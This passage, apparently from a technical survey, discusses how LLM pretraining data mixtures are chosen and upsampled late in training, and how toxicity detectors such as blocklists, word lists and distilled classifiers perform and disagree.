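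Yuan and colleagues, however, found domains whose order of importance reversed when they used ten times as much data. Curves fitted to the small runs also mispredicted the losses in the larger ones. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) reports that the best mixture changes with model size, with larger models benefiting from more knowledge-rich text and less mathematics and code. According to *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026), very small models are poor guides to mathematics and code because they haven't trained enough to do such tasks. Many developers therefore run their tests on mid-sized models, which many research institutes can't afford to do.

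Differences in repetition between the test run and the full run may explain some of these failures, as *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) argues. In the example at the start of this section, the full run reads the mathematics ten times. A test run of 3 billion tokens with the same weights would use 300 million tokens of mathematics, only 3% of what is available, and would show none of the harm from repetition. The remedy is to match the repetition rate, in this case by giving the small model only 30 million tokens of mathematics so that it also reads them ten times.

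Mixtures transfer more easily between models of similar size. In *MergeMix* (2026), a midtraining mixture chosen with an 8-billion-parameter model also beat a hand-tuned mixture on a 16-billion-parameter one. The Olmo 3 team used much smaller models, with 30 million parameters, to choose a mixture for models with 7 and 32 billion. It tested the mixture on 1-billion-parameter models. The test is good evidence that the mixture beats the natural one at that size, but weaker evidence that it is close to the best for the larger models.

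### How often simple baselines do as well

*Aioli* (2024) tested earlier mixing methods on several collections of text and found that none consistently beat the uniform mixture, which needs no extra training runs. Differences in baselines and tests may explain why *Olmix* nevertheless reported a 12% gain. *Aioli* measured how well models predicted text from the groups they had trained on. *Olmix* used 52 tasks, about half of them in mathematics or code, and compared its results with the natural mixture, in which the dedicated code collection made up only 2% of the text.

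Someone who knew the tests could have achieved some of the improvement by adding mathematics and code. Olmix's full recalculation raised code from 2% to 19% and a collection of mathematical web pages from 0.5% to 13.6%, the most that the four-epoch limit allowed. The main comparison didn't include a uniform or hand-set mixture, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain required 832 small runs. The search is probably most useful for choices that are harder to guess, such as how to divide the code among 15 programming languages.

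### The Olmo 3 mixture

Ettinger and colleagues used this method to choose the 5.93 trillion tokens of the Olmo 3 mixture from their larger pool.

| Source | Pool, billions of tokens | Mixture, billions of tokens | Weight | Average epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 8,140 | 4,510 | 76.1% | 0.55 |
| Academic PDFs | 972 | 805 | 13.6% | 0.83 |
| Code | 137 | 409 | 6.9% | 3.0 |
| Mathematical web pages | 34.1 | 152 | 2.6% | 4.5 |
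| arXiv papers | 21.4 | 50.8 | 0.9% | 2.4 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.69 | 2.51 | 0.04% | 0.68 |

The team chose the weights in stages because some sources were ready months before others. It first set the proportions of the sources and the 24 web topics, using DCLM-Baseline while its own web corpus was unfinished. It then set the proportions of the programming languages, and finally those of the PDF topics. The new web mixture gave much more weight to science, mathematics and software development. In tests with 1-billion-parameter models, it improved the average score by 0.056 bits per byte compared with the natural mixture. Scores got worse on 13 of the 54 tasks, but by no more than 0.035 bits per byte.

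The best weights depend on which tests the team wants to improve. Ettinger and colleagues also made mixtures for question answering, mathematics and code separately, and trained a 1-billion-parameter model on each. Lower scores are better:

| Mixture | Question answering | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 1.017 | 0.719 | 0.592 |
| For question answering | 0.972 | 0.643 | 0.535 |
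| For mathematics | 0.979 | 0.586 | 0.497 |
| For code | 0.986 | 0.619 | 0.481 |
| General Olmix mixture | 0.995 | 0.617 | 0.489 |

Each specialised mixture did best on its own subject, and all of them beat the natural mixture on every subject. The general mixture was a compromise, and it did worse on question answering than even the code mixture.

### Sampling more often as quality rises

Olmix sets how much text to take from each topic but not which pages. Like Fang and colleagues, the Olmo 3 team included more copies of better pages instead of relying on a single cut-off. Within each web topic, let x be a page's quality rank, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. The average number of times it appears is

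copies(x) = 0 if x < 0.4, and C × (x − 0.4)^p × e^(λ(x − 0.4)) otherwise

For each topic, a program finds values of C, p and λ such that the total matches the amount specified in the mixture and the top 5% of the text appears at most seven times on average.

Suppose a topic has 100 billion tokens and the mixture calls for 55 billion. With p = 1 and λ = 0, C is about 3.06. The worst 40% of the text never appears, text just above that cut-off appears 0.08 times on average, text between the 70th and 75th percentiles appears about once, and the top 5% appears 1.8 times. Larger values of p or λ would concentrate the sampling further on the best pages. Web text can therefore average 0.55 epochs even when the model trains on some pages several times.

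To compare this with ordinary filters, the team trained 1-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens, imitating the repetition of the full run. Again, lower scores are better:

| Selection | Question answering | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50%, about 1 epoch | 1.042 | 0.863 | 0.943 |
| Top 30%, about 2 epochs | 1.031 | 0.870 | 0.880 |
| Top 10%, about 6 epochs | 1.041 | 0.858 | 0.939 |
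| Top 5%, about 11 epochs | 1.065 | 0.843 | 0.930 |
| More copies of better text | 1.000 | 0.740 | 0.719 |

In another test, combining the topic weights with quality sampling worked better than either alone. On the mathematics measure, where lower is better, quality sampling scored 0.821, topic mixing 0.778, and the two together 0.758. Other teams can try different choices because Ai2's *Dolma 3 Pool* contains the collection before mixing, with the web pages stored by topic and quality tier.

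### How the mixture treats adult content, crime and politics

A team could use the same weights to reduce topics in which toxic text is common. Setting a domain's weight to zero removes it, as Longpre and colleagues did in some experiments. Chen and colleagues published the weights from their 64-domain test, which show what happens to such topics when a team optimises only for benchmarks. The final Olmo 3 mixture used different weights, a different web corpus and a longer training run.

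| Web topic | Natural mixture | All weights recalculated | Some weights reused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult content | 1.08% | 0.63% | 0.41% |
| Crime and law | 2.72% | 1.00% | 0.55% |
| Politics | 9.77% | 3.45% | 1.17% |
| Social life | 3.50% | 1.85% | 1.11% |
| All 24 web topics | 79.9% | 53.1% | 33.6% |

Adult content fell by 42% in one version and 63% in the other, mostly because the method replaced web text with code, papers and mathematics. As a share of the web text alone, it fell from 1.36% to about 1.2% in both versions, while politics fell from 12.2% to 6.5% or 3.5%, depending on the version. None of the 52 tasks tested toxic generation or toxicity identification, so they provided no basis for treating adult content as worse than politics.

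The KL penalty also makes it unlikely that a topic will disappear. At 0.41% of a run of 1 trillion tokens, adult content would still amount to about 4 billion tokens. The classifier also mistakes some adult pages for health or entertainment, and those pages appear as often as others in that category. Since a topic weight applies equally to a racist rant and a careful report about racism, lowering the weight of politics reduces both.

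The same kind of search could account for toxicity if a team scored its small models on toxic generation and toxicity identification as well as on knowledge and code. The team would then have to decide how much benchmark performance to give up for a less toxic model, and judge whether a 30-million-parameter model's behaviour predicts that of a much larger one.

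## Upsampling selected domains late in training

DoReMi, RegMix and Olmix each produce one set of domain weights for a whole training run. In domain upsampling, developers change the weights for the midtraining or annealing stage to include more text from selected domains, such as mathematics and code, and less ordinary web text. The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the model's parameters, often falls towards zero during this stage.

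### The experiment that introduced domain upsampling

The term comes from *Does your data spark joy?* (2024), by Blakeney, Paul and colleagues at Databricks. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on 1 trillion tokens from four groups of public datasets. They set the starting data mix by a rough rule: half an epoch of domain-specific text (small, carefully processed collections such as Wikipedia), half an epoch of well-filtered web text, one epoch of code, and lightly filtered web text for the rest. For the last 200 billion tokens, they dropped the lightly filtered web text and raised the shares of code and domain-specific text.

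| Group | Share of first 800 billion tokens | Share of last 200 billion | Epochs without the change | Epochs with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightly filtered web text | 34.35% | 0% | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Well-filtered web text | 36.70% | 30% | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Domain-specific text | 7.17% | 35% | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| Code | 21.78% | 35% | 1.00 | 1.12 |

The share of domain-specific text rises almost fivefold, but the model still isn't trained on all of it. This text contains about 143 billion tokens. The first 800 billion tokens of training include 57.4 billion of them, and the last 200 billion include another 70 billion, for a total of 127.4 billion, or 0.89 epochs. Developers can therefore upsample a domain late in training without repeating it, if they have left enough of it unused until then.

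The team also varied the length of the late stage. GSM8K contains grade-school math problems, and HumanEval asks for short Python programs. The overall average covers 35 tasks in six categories, scaled so that random guessing scores zero.

| Share of training with the late mixture | MMLU | GSM8K | HumanEval | Reading comprehension | Language understanding | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
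| 0% | 35.69 | 14.71 | 17.23 | 37.02 | 61.52 | 35.37 |
| 5% | 40.20 | 16.98 | 18.50 | 41.23 | 61.05 | 37.63 |
| 10% | 43.19 | 20.47 | 20.39 | 43.35 | 60.41 | 38.46 |
| 20% | 42.59 | 22.97 | 23.40 | 45.45 | 60.08 | 39.32 |
| 30% | 41.78 | 24.56 | 24.17 | 42.50 | 60.35 | 38.89 |

With the late mixture for the last 20% of training, MMLU rose by 6.9 points, GSM8K by 8.3 and HumanEval by 6.2. Meta's Llama 2 model of the same size, trained on twice as many tokens, scored 45.51 on MMLU but only 14.25 on GSM8K and 13.55 on HumanEval.

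Mathematics and code scores kept improving as the late stage grew longer, but MMLU peaked when that stage was 10% of the training run, and the overall average peaked at 20%. Blakeney and colleagues recommend 10% to 20%. They also infer that using the late mixture for the whole run would produce a worse general model, although they tested it only up to 30%.

The results don't fully separate the effect of training on domain-specific text late from the effect of training on more of it. The model with a 20% late stage was trained on about 56 billion more tokens of such text than the model without one. A third model, trained on the same 127 billion domain-specific tokens spread evenly over the run, would have shown how much of the gain came from timing. Blakeney and colleagues accept that some fixed mixture might do as well, but point out that searching for it would take many full training runs.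 Testing a late stage takes only a tenth or a fifth of a run, and it starts from a model good enough for benchmarks to detect differences between mixtures, whereas halfway through training their model scored 24.70 on MMLU, no better than guessing.

They used this kind of test to measure what the mathematical text contributed, repeating the 10% late stage without it and keeping the shares of the four groups the same. GSM8K fell from 20.47 to 11.37 and MMLU from 43.19 to 29.71, both below the scores of the model with no late stage. HumanEval rose slightly, from 20.39 to 21.15. The team concluded that the mathematical datasets account for most of the model's mathematical knowledge and reasoning. But reading comprehension also fell, from 43.35 to 26.48, which a lack of mathematics doesn't obviously explain. The paper gives only one result for each setting, so it is hard to tell how much of such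 a drop is due to chance.

### Which parts of its training a model retains

Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2026), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, offer an explanation of why timing matters. After training a model, they run it again over its own training batches, in the original order, and record the loss on each one:

re-evaluation loss at step t = L(B_t; θ_T)

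Here B_t is the batch from step t and θ_T is the parameters at the end of training. Plotting this loss against t gives the training re-evaluation curve. Every batch comes from the same mixture, so the curve would be flat if the model retained all of them equally well. In practice the curve has a dip, where the final model predicts the batches better than it predicts the others.

The position of the dip depends mainly on the optimizer, the procedure that turns each batch into a change in the parameters. The usual choice is AdamW. At each step, it multiplies the parameters by 1 − ηλ and then adds a new update, where η is the learning rate and λ the weight decay. Older updates therefore fade, over roughly 1/(ηλ) steps. A run of D tokens in batches of B tokens has D/B steps, so this timescale, as a fraction of the whole run, is

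τ = B / (ηλD)

Suppose a team trains on 100 billion tokens in batches of 1 million, with η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1. The run has 100,000 steps, the timescale is 10,000 steps, and τ is 0.1. If the learning rate stays constant, an update made 10,000 steps before the end keeps 37% of its original size, and one made halfway through the run keeps less than 1%.

This alone would favour putting the best data at the very end. But the learning rate usually falls during training, which also shrinks the new updates. The share of the final parameters that comes from step i is

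c_i = η_i λ × (1 − η_{i+1} λ) × (1 − η_{i+2} λ) × … × (1 − η_T λ)

Early in training, c_i is small because so many later steps have shrunk the update. If the learning rate ends at zero, c_i is also small for the last few steps, because η_i is. The largest values lie in between. Early updates also lose some of their usefulness because the rest of the model changes after them, so Bergsma and colleagues add a second factor:

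predicted curve = 1 − √c × (fraction of training completed)^m

They fitted a rule for m on models with 111 million parameters. The predicted curves correlated with the measured ones at about 0.98, even for models with 3.3 billion parameters.

To test whether selected data works best when placed at the dip, the team trained 610-million-parameter models on 50 billion tokens. Five billion of those tokens came from a mixture with 30% GitHub code, and the team placed them in a different tenth of training for each model. They repeated this for three learning-rate schedules. Under each schedule, the model that best predicted code-rich text was the one trained on the mixture where the curve was lowest.

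When the learning rate dropped to a hundredth of its peak after 70% of training, the best position for the selected text was before the drop, even though loss on new text fell quickly after it. When the learning rate instead fell steadily to zero, the last tenth of training was the best of the ten positions. The curve turned upwards just before the end, however, so a shorter block of selected text would probably do better slightly earlier.

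Spreading the code-rich text evenly over the run worked better than concentrating it at any position except the best one, so a badly timed late stage can be worse than a constant mixture. However, models trained on the code at the best position were the worst at predicting general text, because the code replaced general text there.

The same approach worked, though with small effects, when the team continued training a 3.9-billion-parameter model already trained on about 900 billion tokens. They trained it on 18 billion more, including 1.3 billion from a mixture with extra mathematics. At all three learning rates, placing the extra-mathematics mixture halfway through the additional training gave a lower loss on mathematical web pages than placing it at the end. At the highest learning rate, however, the model was worse than before the additional training even with the better placement.

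### Why annealing didn't help Llama 3 405B

Meta tested late upsampling by annealing its Llama 3 models on the training questions from GSM8K and MATH, a harder set of mathematics problems. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that this improved the 8-billion-parameter model's performance on separate validation questions by 24.0% for GSM8K and 6.4% for MATH, but made almost no difference to the 405-billion-parameter model. Meta suggested that the larger model already reasoned well enough not to need such examples. Outside this experiment, Meta kept the training sets of common benchmarks out of its annealing data.

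Bergsma and colleagues think the large model barely learned from the added text. Its learning rate fell from 0.0000008 to zero over the last 40 million tokens. Each batch contained 16 million tokens, so the stage lasted about three steps. With so few steps and such a low learning rate, c_i is almost zero for every step.

Both explanations could be partly right. Testing the second would require annealing the large model again, for longer or at a higher learning rate, and Bergsma and colleagues did not retrain any of the published models they analysed. Their formula also doesn't directly explain why 10% to 20% worked best at Databricks, which used a different optimizer, LionW, and a different learning-rate schedule.

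### Late mixtures in Olmo 2 and Olmo 3

The Allen Institute used late mixtures of 50, 100 and 300 billion tokens for Olmo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. A mathematics collection of 10.7 billion tokens made up 20.8%, 17.5% and 10.8% of these mixtures, respectively, according to the breakdown in *OLMo-Detect* (2026). Unlike the Databricks team, the developers had to repeat text to fill the longer mixtures. They used the mathematics collection twice in the 100-billion-token mixture and four times in the largest (*2 OLMo 2 Furious*, 2025). They then averaged the parameters of several models trained on these mixtures. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the late stage covered the last 5.7% of training, which matches the dip that Bergsma and colleagues predict for it.

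For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues replaced much more of the web text. More than half of their 100-billion-token late mixture was synthetic.

| Kind of text | Share of the Olmo 3 late mixture |
|---|---|
| Web pages | 27% |
| Code, half of it synthetic | 20% |
| Synthetic mathematics | 19% |
| Synthetic questions and answers | 14% |
| Worked reasoning written by language models | 8% |
| Instructions with responses | 6% |
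| Academic PDFs | 5% |

They chose the sources with short tests called microanneals. In a standard test, they took a partly trained model and continued training it on 5 billion tokens from the candidate source and 5 billion of web text. They compared the result with the same model continued on 10 billion tokens of web text alone. For mathematics alone, they ran 80 tests on 25 sources. Sources that did well went into full trials of the 100-billion-token mixture, which they revised over five rounds.

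The tests often showed a gain in one subject and a loss in another. Two new sets of synthetic reasoning problems raised GSM8K from 18.4 to 26.8 and HumanEval from 7.9 to 19.5, but lowered MMLU from 55.2 to 53.7. Full-length trials of more extreme mixtures showed the same pattern:

| Late mixture | Multiple choice, science | Multiple choice, other subjects | Written answers | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
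| Web, questions and instructions only | 66.3 | 78.1 | 72.5 | 27.5 | 11.9 |
| Mostly mathematics, code and reasoning | 62.5 | 69.6 | 65.9 | 60.8 | 35.6 |
| Final mixture | 66.4 | 77.4 | 73.1 | 57.3 | 31.2 |

The final mixture scored a few points below the best in mathematics and code and close to the best on everything else. Its web pages from the main pool came from the top 10% by quality score, in their natural topic proportions. The topic weights that had helped in the main stage made no difference here, so the team dropped them.

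A small amount of late data can change how a model writes as well as what it knows. When Ettinger and colleagues included conversations with special markers separating user and assistant turns, the model began producing those markers in its answers. Its GSM8K score fell from 49.43 to 0, mostly because the grading program could no longer read the answers. When they used the same conversations with ordinary text in place of the markers, the score was 46.02.

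Data used late in training also often resembles the tests. The team found whole validation and test sets inside instruction and question-answering collections and removed them. Removing them lowered scores on some benchmarks, including the reading tests DROP and SQuAD, so some late-stage gains at other laboratories could come from leaked questions. But leakage doesn't always raise scores. Copies of GSM8K had also leaked into the data, and Olmo 3 did better on that test after the team removed them.

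### Jais 2 and other recent models

*Jais 2* (2026), the report on a family of Arabic and English models with up to 70 billion parameters, describes a late stage that takes the last 10% of training. The developers cite Blakeney and colleagues for the idea. They compared four late mixtures with the unchanged one, using models with 2.7 billion parameters:

| Arabic / web / mathematics / code | Arabic tests | English tests | GSM8K |
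|---|---|---|---|
| 28 / 40 / 20 / 10% (unchanged) | 42.52 | 47.50 | 3.36 |
| 40 / 27 / 15 / 10% | 42.74 | 47.63 | 2.12 |
| 80 / 7 / 5 / 5% | 43.00 | 46.99 | 2.43 |
| 5 / 10 / 80 / 5% | 41.35 | 46.64 | 3.34 |
| 20 / 24 / 40 / 15% (chosen) | 42.66 | 47.71 | 2.35 |

The report describes consistent improvements of 5% to 9%, but this comparison doesn't show them. The chosen mixture gained about 0.1 points in Arabic and 0.2 in English. GSM8K scores fell with every new mixture, including the one with 80% mathematics. All the models answered fewer than 4% of the GSM8K questions correctly, so the test probably can't measure differences between these mixtures. Blakeney and colleagues hoped to avoid this problem by working with larger models.

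Other teams have published scores from before and after the late stage. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) reports that the GSM8K score rose from 6.7% to 23.5%. In *Covenant-72B* (2026), MMLU rose from 62.5 to 67.1 after about 14 billion tokens of annealing, while scores on some easier tests fell slightly, such as HellaSwag, from 81.4 to 80.6. The falling learning rate and the extra training also affect these scores, so the comparisons don't isolate the effect of the mixture.

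The late stage is also becoming a larger part of training. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) reports that the Loopie models were first trained for four epochs on 570 billion tokens of well-filtered web text. The pool for annealing held 1.26 trillion tokens, more than half the length of the first stage. Instruction-style examples made up 28% of the pool, and web text that no model had rewritten made up only about 2%.

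### Mixing specialised text in earlier

Several studies question whether developers should save specialised text for the end of training. In *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025) trained small models on 128 billion tokens, mostly from C4, and added code at different points. They then fine-tuned each model on Python programs and measured its loss on new ones. For a 1-billion-parameter model, introducing a mixture with 20% code early in training lowered this loss from 2.174 to 1.888. Adding mathematics, instructions or better web text instead made no difference.

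Liu and colleagues trained models of 70 and 160 million parameters, varying both when the new mixture started and how much code it contained. A mixture with 80% code gave the best result when it started early, but did much worse than a mixture with 10% code when it started after 105 billion tokens. The amount of code explains part of the early advantage, since a model trained on 80% code after the first 12 billion tokens sees about 93 billion tokens of code. But it can't explain the late result, because the worse mixture contained eight times as much code as the better one. They suggest that a model becomes less able to adapt to a sudden change as training goes on.

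Blakeney and colleagues had no such trouble when they used 35% code in the last fifth of training. But their models had trained on about 22% code from the start, whereas C4's rules remove most code. Models probably adapt more easily to a late increase in a familiar domain than to a new domain introduced late.

*The Finetuner's Fallacy* (Baek, Maini and colleagues, 2026) makes a stronger case for starting early. The researchers, working at DatologyAI, which sells data curation, took three collections of about 300 million tokens each, covering chemistry, symbolic music and mathematical proofs. They trained 1-billion-parameter models on 200 billion tokens, with up to 5% from one collection, and then fine-tuned each model on that collection. At 5%, pretraining made 33 passes over the collection. Compared with saving the collection for fine-tuning, mixing it in lowered the final loss on new text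 of the same kind by 2.0% for music, 1.5% for proofs and 0.8% for chemistry. The models also forgot less general text during fine-tuning. General text in the same batches seems to have kept the models from memorising the collection.

The result reversed when the collection had only 30 million tokens of music. Making music 1% of the data for the last 20 billion tokens then worked better than including it from the start at any of the tested shares. The number of repetitions can't be the whole reason, because the team also tested a 0.1% share over 200 billion tokens. Both come to 200 million tokens of music, or about seven passes through the collection.

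*Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why including a small share of specialised text early in training can help. In its simplified setting, a model learns a pattern only if the pattern's strength in the data exceeds a threshold. If a pattern has strength β in the specialised text, and that text makes up a fraction α of the pretraining data, the pattern's strength in the mixture is αβ. A small α is enough if β is large, but with α = 0 the model never learns the pattern during pretraining.

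### Keeping general text in the late stage

Replaying general text late in training, the opposite adjustment, can also help. Developers usually do this so that the model doesn't forget the general text, but Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, found that it also improved predictions in the target domain. They trained 150-million-parameter models on 4 billion tokens, of which only 4 million came from the target domain. Without replay, a model would have needed 1.53 times as much code, 1.85 times as much mathematics or 2.06 times as much instruction text to reach the same loss.

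Moving some of the target text to the first stage raised these figures to 2.49 for mathematics and 4.80 for instructions, but didn't help further with code. Replay stopped being useful once the models had trained on most of the target text early. Baek and colleagues found that replay could not fully replace early mixing. In their music experiments, a model that trained on the music during pretraining, without replay, beat one that got both the music and the replay only at the end.

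These studies support keeping some general text in a late mixture and introducing unfamiliar domains before the last stage. They don't show that late upsampling is a mistake, because all the experiments on early mixing used models with at most 3 billion parameters, and most tested models after fine-tuning on the same domain. Early mixing also requires a new training run, while a developer can try several late mixtures on one existing model.

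### No measurements of toxicity

None of these comparisons of late mixtures includes a score for toxic generation or toxicity identification, so the evidence doesn't show whether late upsampling makes a model more or less likely to produce toxic text. The 35 tasks in the Databricks experiment cover knowledge, reasoning, language, reading and programming. Bergsma and colleagues and Liu and colleagues measured loss, and Ettinger and colleagues chose the Olmo 3 late mixture by its scores on knowledge, mathematics and code. The Jais 2 developers worked on safety in data preparation, fine-tuning and prompting, but compared their late mixtures only on Arabic, English and mathematics.

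Upsampling domains late in training could raise or lower the amount of toxic text in the last stage. Replacing lightly filtered web pages with synthetic mathematics removes a good deal of abuse and pornography. Adding more books might have the opposite effect, since books often score high for toxicity. If a model best retains text from the dip in the curve, toxic passages there should also affect it more than the same passages would earlier. Bergsma and colleagues suggest placing biased or otherwise undesirable text away from the dip, so that the model retains less of it, but they haven't tested this.

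A developer could measure the effect of a late mixture by making two copies of a partly trained model, finishing one with the old mixture and the other with the new one, and giving both the same toxicity tests. Testing a single model before and after its late stage would be easier, but the results would be harder to interpret because the falling learning rate also changes the model.

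## Detecting toxic text, and what the detectors miss

Developers need a detector to count or remove toxic text in a corpus. The detectors that need the least compute look up a page's address in a list, and those that need the most use a large language model to read the page and classify the intent behind it. Even the compute-heavy detectors recognise pornography much better than hatred.

### Lists of addresses and words

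Filtering by web address is fast. Ettinger and colleagues used it to drop 2.3 billion documents, or 0.9% of their crawl, for Olmo 3. It took under 2% of the processing time for their rule-based filters, while language identification took 14%.

Many teams use UT1, a public list that sorts websites into categories such as adult, phishing and malware. The *FLUX* pipeline rejects a page if its domain appears in any category, then rejects any remaining page with a banned word in its address. In 10,000 Common Crawl files, UT1 removed 12,057 documents and the banned words removed another 3,284. *From Data to Device* (2026), which describes a small German-first model for phones, combines UT1 with rules against profanity. *FineWeb2* uses the same kind of adult-content blocklist as FineWeb.

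Blocklists suit sites devoted to one kind of content. A developer can't use a blocklist to remove a racist thread from a general forum without removing the whole forum. Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Toxicity of the Commons*, note that lists like UT1 may reduce pornography but don't directly address other toxic text.

The best-known word list is the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words", also called the Shutterstock list. C4's obscenity rule uses this list and ignores context. Arnett and colleagues found many uses of "bitch" in a collection of old newspapers, all referring to dogs or other animals. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, ran the list over Common Crawl sentences that mention people by name. One of the five most common matches was "dick", presumably sometimes as a man's name. They also tested a list of slurs from Hatebase,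 whose most common matches included "slave" and "married to".

Requiring two different words from the list should prevent some of these mistakes. *mOSCAR* (2024), which describes a multilingual corpus, uses this rule because a word like "breast" is often harmless. The rule removed 0.5% to 2.1% of documents, depending on how much text a language had. The developers read 1,000 of the removed documents in English and 1,000 in French, and found toxic content in 568. If that is the total for both languages, 28% of the sampled removals were correct.

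Word lists also miss a lot of toxic text. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) reports that a lexicon of toxic terms flagged only 0.01% of C4 documents, while a classifier trained on Wikipedia and Twitter text flagged 5.75%. Part of the gap is probably abuse that contains no listed word. But a document also counted as toxic if the classifier flagged any one of its sentences. If a classifier wrongly flags one harmless sentence in 200, independently of the others, a harmless page of 50 sentences has a 1 − 0.995⁵⁰, or 22%, chance of being flagged.

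### Classifiers trained on comments

In Tech Brew's *How Google's forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023), Lucy Vasserman of Jigsaw said that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had used Perspective to evaluate their models' output and reduce harmful training data. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) describes filtering C4 with much lower thresholds than Jigsaw suggests. Removing documents that scored above 0.2 left 85% of the corpus, while thresholds of 0.1 and 0.05 left 57% and 22%. Most of the documents removed at the 0.05 threshold are very unlikely to have been abusive.

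Perspective's request limits made it impractical for billions of documents, so a team at NVIDIA trained its own classifier to imitate it for *Data, Data Everywhere* (2024). The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.8 on 50,000 Common Crawl documents. This solves the problem of speed, but a classifier that imitates Perspective well also reproduces its mistakes.

The open alternatives to Perspective are often trained on similar data. The fastText classifiers in *Dolma* were trained on forum comments that Jigsaw had released. So was Detoxify, which Hartmann and colleagues call the most used open alternative. According to its documentation, it scores profanity as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author". HateBERT is a version of BERT trained further on posts from communities that Reddit had banned for abuse. For Gopher, DeepMind used SafeSearch, Google's filter for explicit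 search results, which Arnett and colleagues describe as mainly a pornography filter.

These classifiers often disagree about which text is toxic. Stranisci and Hardmeier ran three of them on the same sentences. Perspective flagged 459 sentences, an open classifier called profanity-check flagged 2,155, and Dolma's fastText classifier flagged 2,649. Profanity-check flagged 90% of the sentences that Perspective did, but only 36% of those that fastText did.

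Detectors can also flag similar amounts of text but find different things. Luccioni and Viviano (2021), in *What's in the Box?*, tested three hate-speech detectors on 5.8 million pages from a 2020 crawl. The detectors flagged 4.0%, 5.2% and 6.4% of the pages. The one based on a word list found racial slurs. HateSonar, a classifier trained on tweets and web forums, also found debates about racial supremacy and racist conspiracy theories. Many of the pages flagged by DELIMIT, which is based on BERT, were pornography that mentioned violence against particular ethnic groups.

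Quality filters are a poor substitute for toxicity detectors. Luccioni and Viviano used CCNet's perplexity score to divide their pages into three equal groups. Pages with ten or more sexual terms made up 0.08% of the best group and 1.98% of the worst, but DELIMIT flagged 5.8% of the best group for hate speech and 5.7% of the worst. Stranisci and Hardmeier tested a quality classifier that used an imitation of WebText as its reference set. It removed 45% of all sentences, but only 31% of those that the toxicity filters had flagged.

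### Old books and newspapers

Arnett and colleagues needed a toxicity detector for Common Corpus, a large collection of public-domain text. Much of it is 18th- and 19th-century books and newspapers, with errors from the software that converted page scans into text. An existing classifier gave higher scores to passages with many capital letters and was too sensitive to words such as "fear" and "army".

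ToxicCommons is a published dataset of 2 million passages in nine languages, labelled for toxicity by Llama 3.1. Its creators first labelled 15 passages by hand and used them to refine the prompt. They had also tried GPT-3.5, which tended to score passages too low, and Claude 3 Haiku, which scored them too high and refused most often. Llama scored each passage from 0 to 3 in five categories: violence, and bias based on race or origin, gender or sexuality, religion, and ability. A passage that mentions a stereotype objectively scores 0, and one that openly promotes hatred scores 3. The team used about 640,000 of the labels to train a small classifier called Celadon.

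Celadon labeled 100,000 passages in 5 minutes on one chip, while Llama took 205 minutes. *Common Corpus* (2025) reports that its developers used Celadon to filter the collection before release.

Celadon's accuracy figures overstate how well it detects toxic text. It gave the right score for ability-based bias 98.5% of the time, but about 98% of the training passages had a score of 0 in that category, so a program that always answered 0 would do almost as well. Arnett and colleagues consider the usual measures misleading because of this imbalance. A weighted accuracy that corrects for it was only 70%.

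*Apertus* trains its own classifiers on ToxicCommons, plus another dataset for Chinese, but uses a much lower threshold for toxicity than Arnett and colleagues. Arnett and colleagues treat a passage as non-toxic if its five scores add up to 3 or less, unless a single category accounts for all 3 points. *Apertus* counts any total above 0 as toxic. A passage that only implies a bias against one group is therefore non-toxic under Arnett and colleagues' rule but toxic under the *Apertus* rule, although both use the same labels.

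The Apertus filter was also trained largely on old books and newspapers, although it was used to clean modern web pages. The team chose the final version of each classifier by its accuracy on held-out examples from the same labelled data, which may not predict its accuracy on the web.

### Imitating a large model's judgment

Like FineWeb-Edu's classifier, Celadon was trained to reproduce a larger model's labels, an approach called distillation. Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026) applied distillation to general data curation in *propella-1*. They had several frontier models label documents according to a manual of about 8,000 words, then trained models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters to reproduce those labels. The small models cover 57 languages, can read up to 64,000 tokens at once, and give each document 18 labels, including a five-level safety rating. Commercial content filters sometimes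 blocked problematic documents, so the team labelled a few by hand.

The largest of these models takes about 10 chip-hours per million documents. At that rate, labelling the 9.7 billion web documents that remained after deduplication for Olmo 3 would take about 100,000 chip-hours. This is about 7% of the chip-hours used to train the larger Olmo 3 model, so the compute needed doesn't by itself rule out such detectors for a well-funded team. Their accuracy on toxic text is less certain, since Idahl and colleagues measured agreement with Gemini 3 Pro, not with human readers.

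*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) applied a classifier called SafeLM to 500 billion tokens of the finished Olmo 3 mixture. SafeLM rates documents from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful). Documents rated 3 or higher contained 5.5% of the tokens, even though they had already passed the Olmo team's web address and quality filters. Some of those documents are probably false alarms.

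Developers often don't say which detector they used. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports and found no description of a harm filter for GPT-4, Claude or DeepSeek-V3, among others. The report on Google's Gemma mentions heuristics and classifiers without naming them. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing "not safe for work" content from the pretraining data and says detectors for individual harms will come later.

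### Separating toxic pages from pages about toxic subjects

The detectors described so far mostly score a text as more or less toxic, which makes it easy to confuse a page that promotes suicide with one that tries to prevent it. Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Pretraining*, use three classes instead. A toxic page promotes or contains harm, a topical page discusses a harmful subject neutrally or critically, and a safe page does neither. The team at Microsoft applied these classes separately to five kinds of harm:

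- hate and violence, where a history of riots is topical and a page that endorses terrorism is toxic;
- ideological harm, which includes misinformation, conspiracy theories and political radicalisation;
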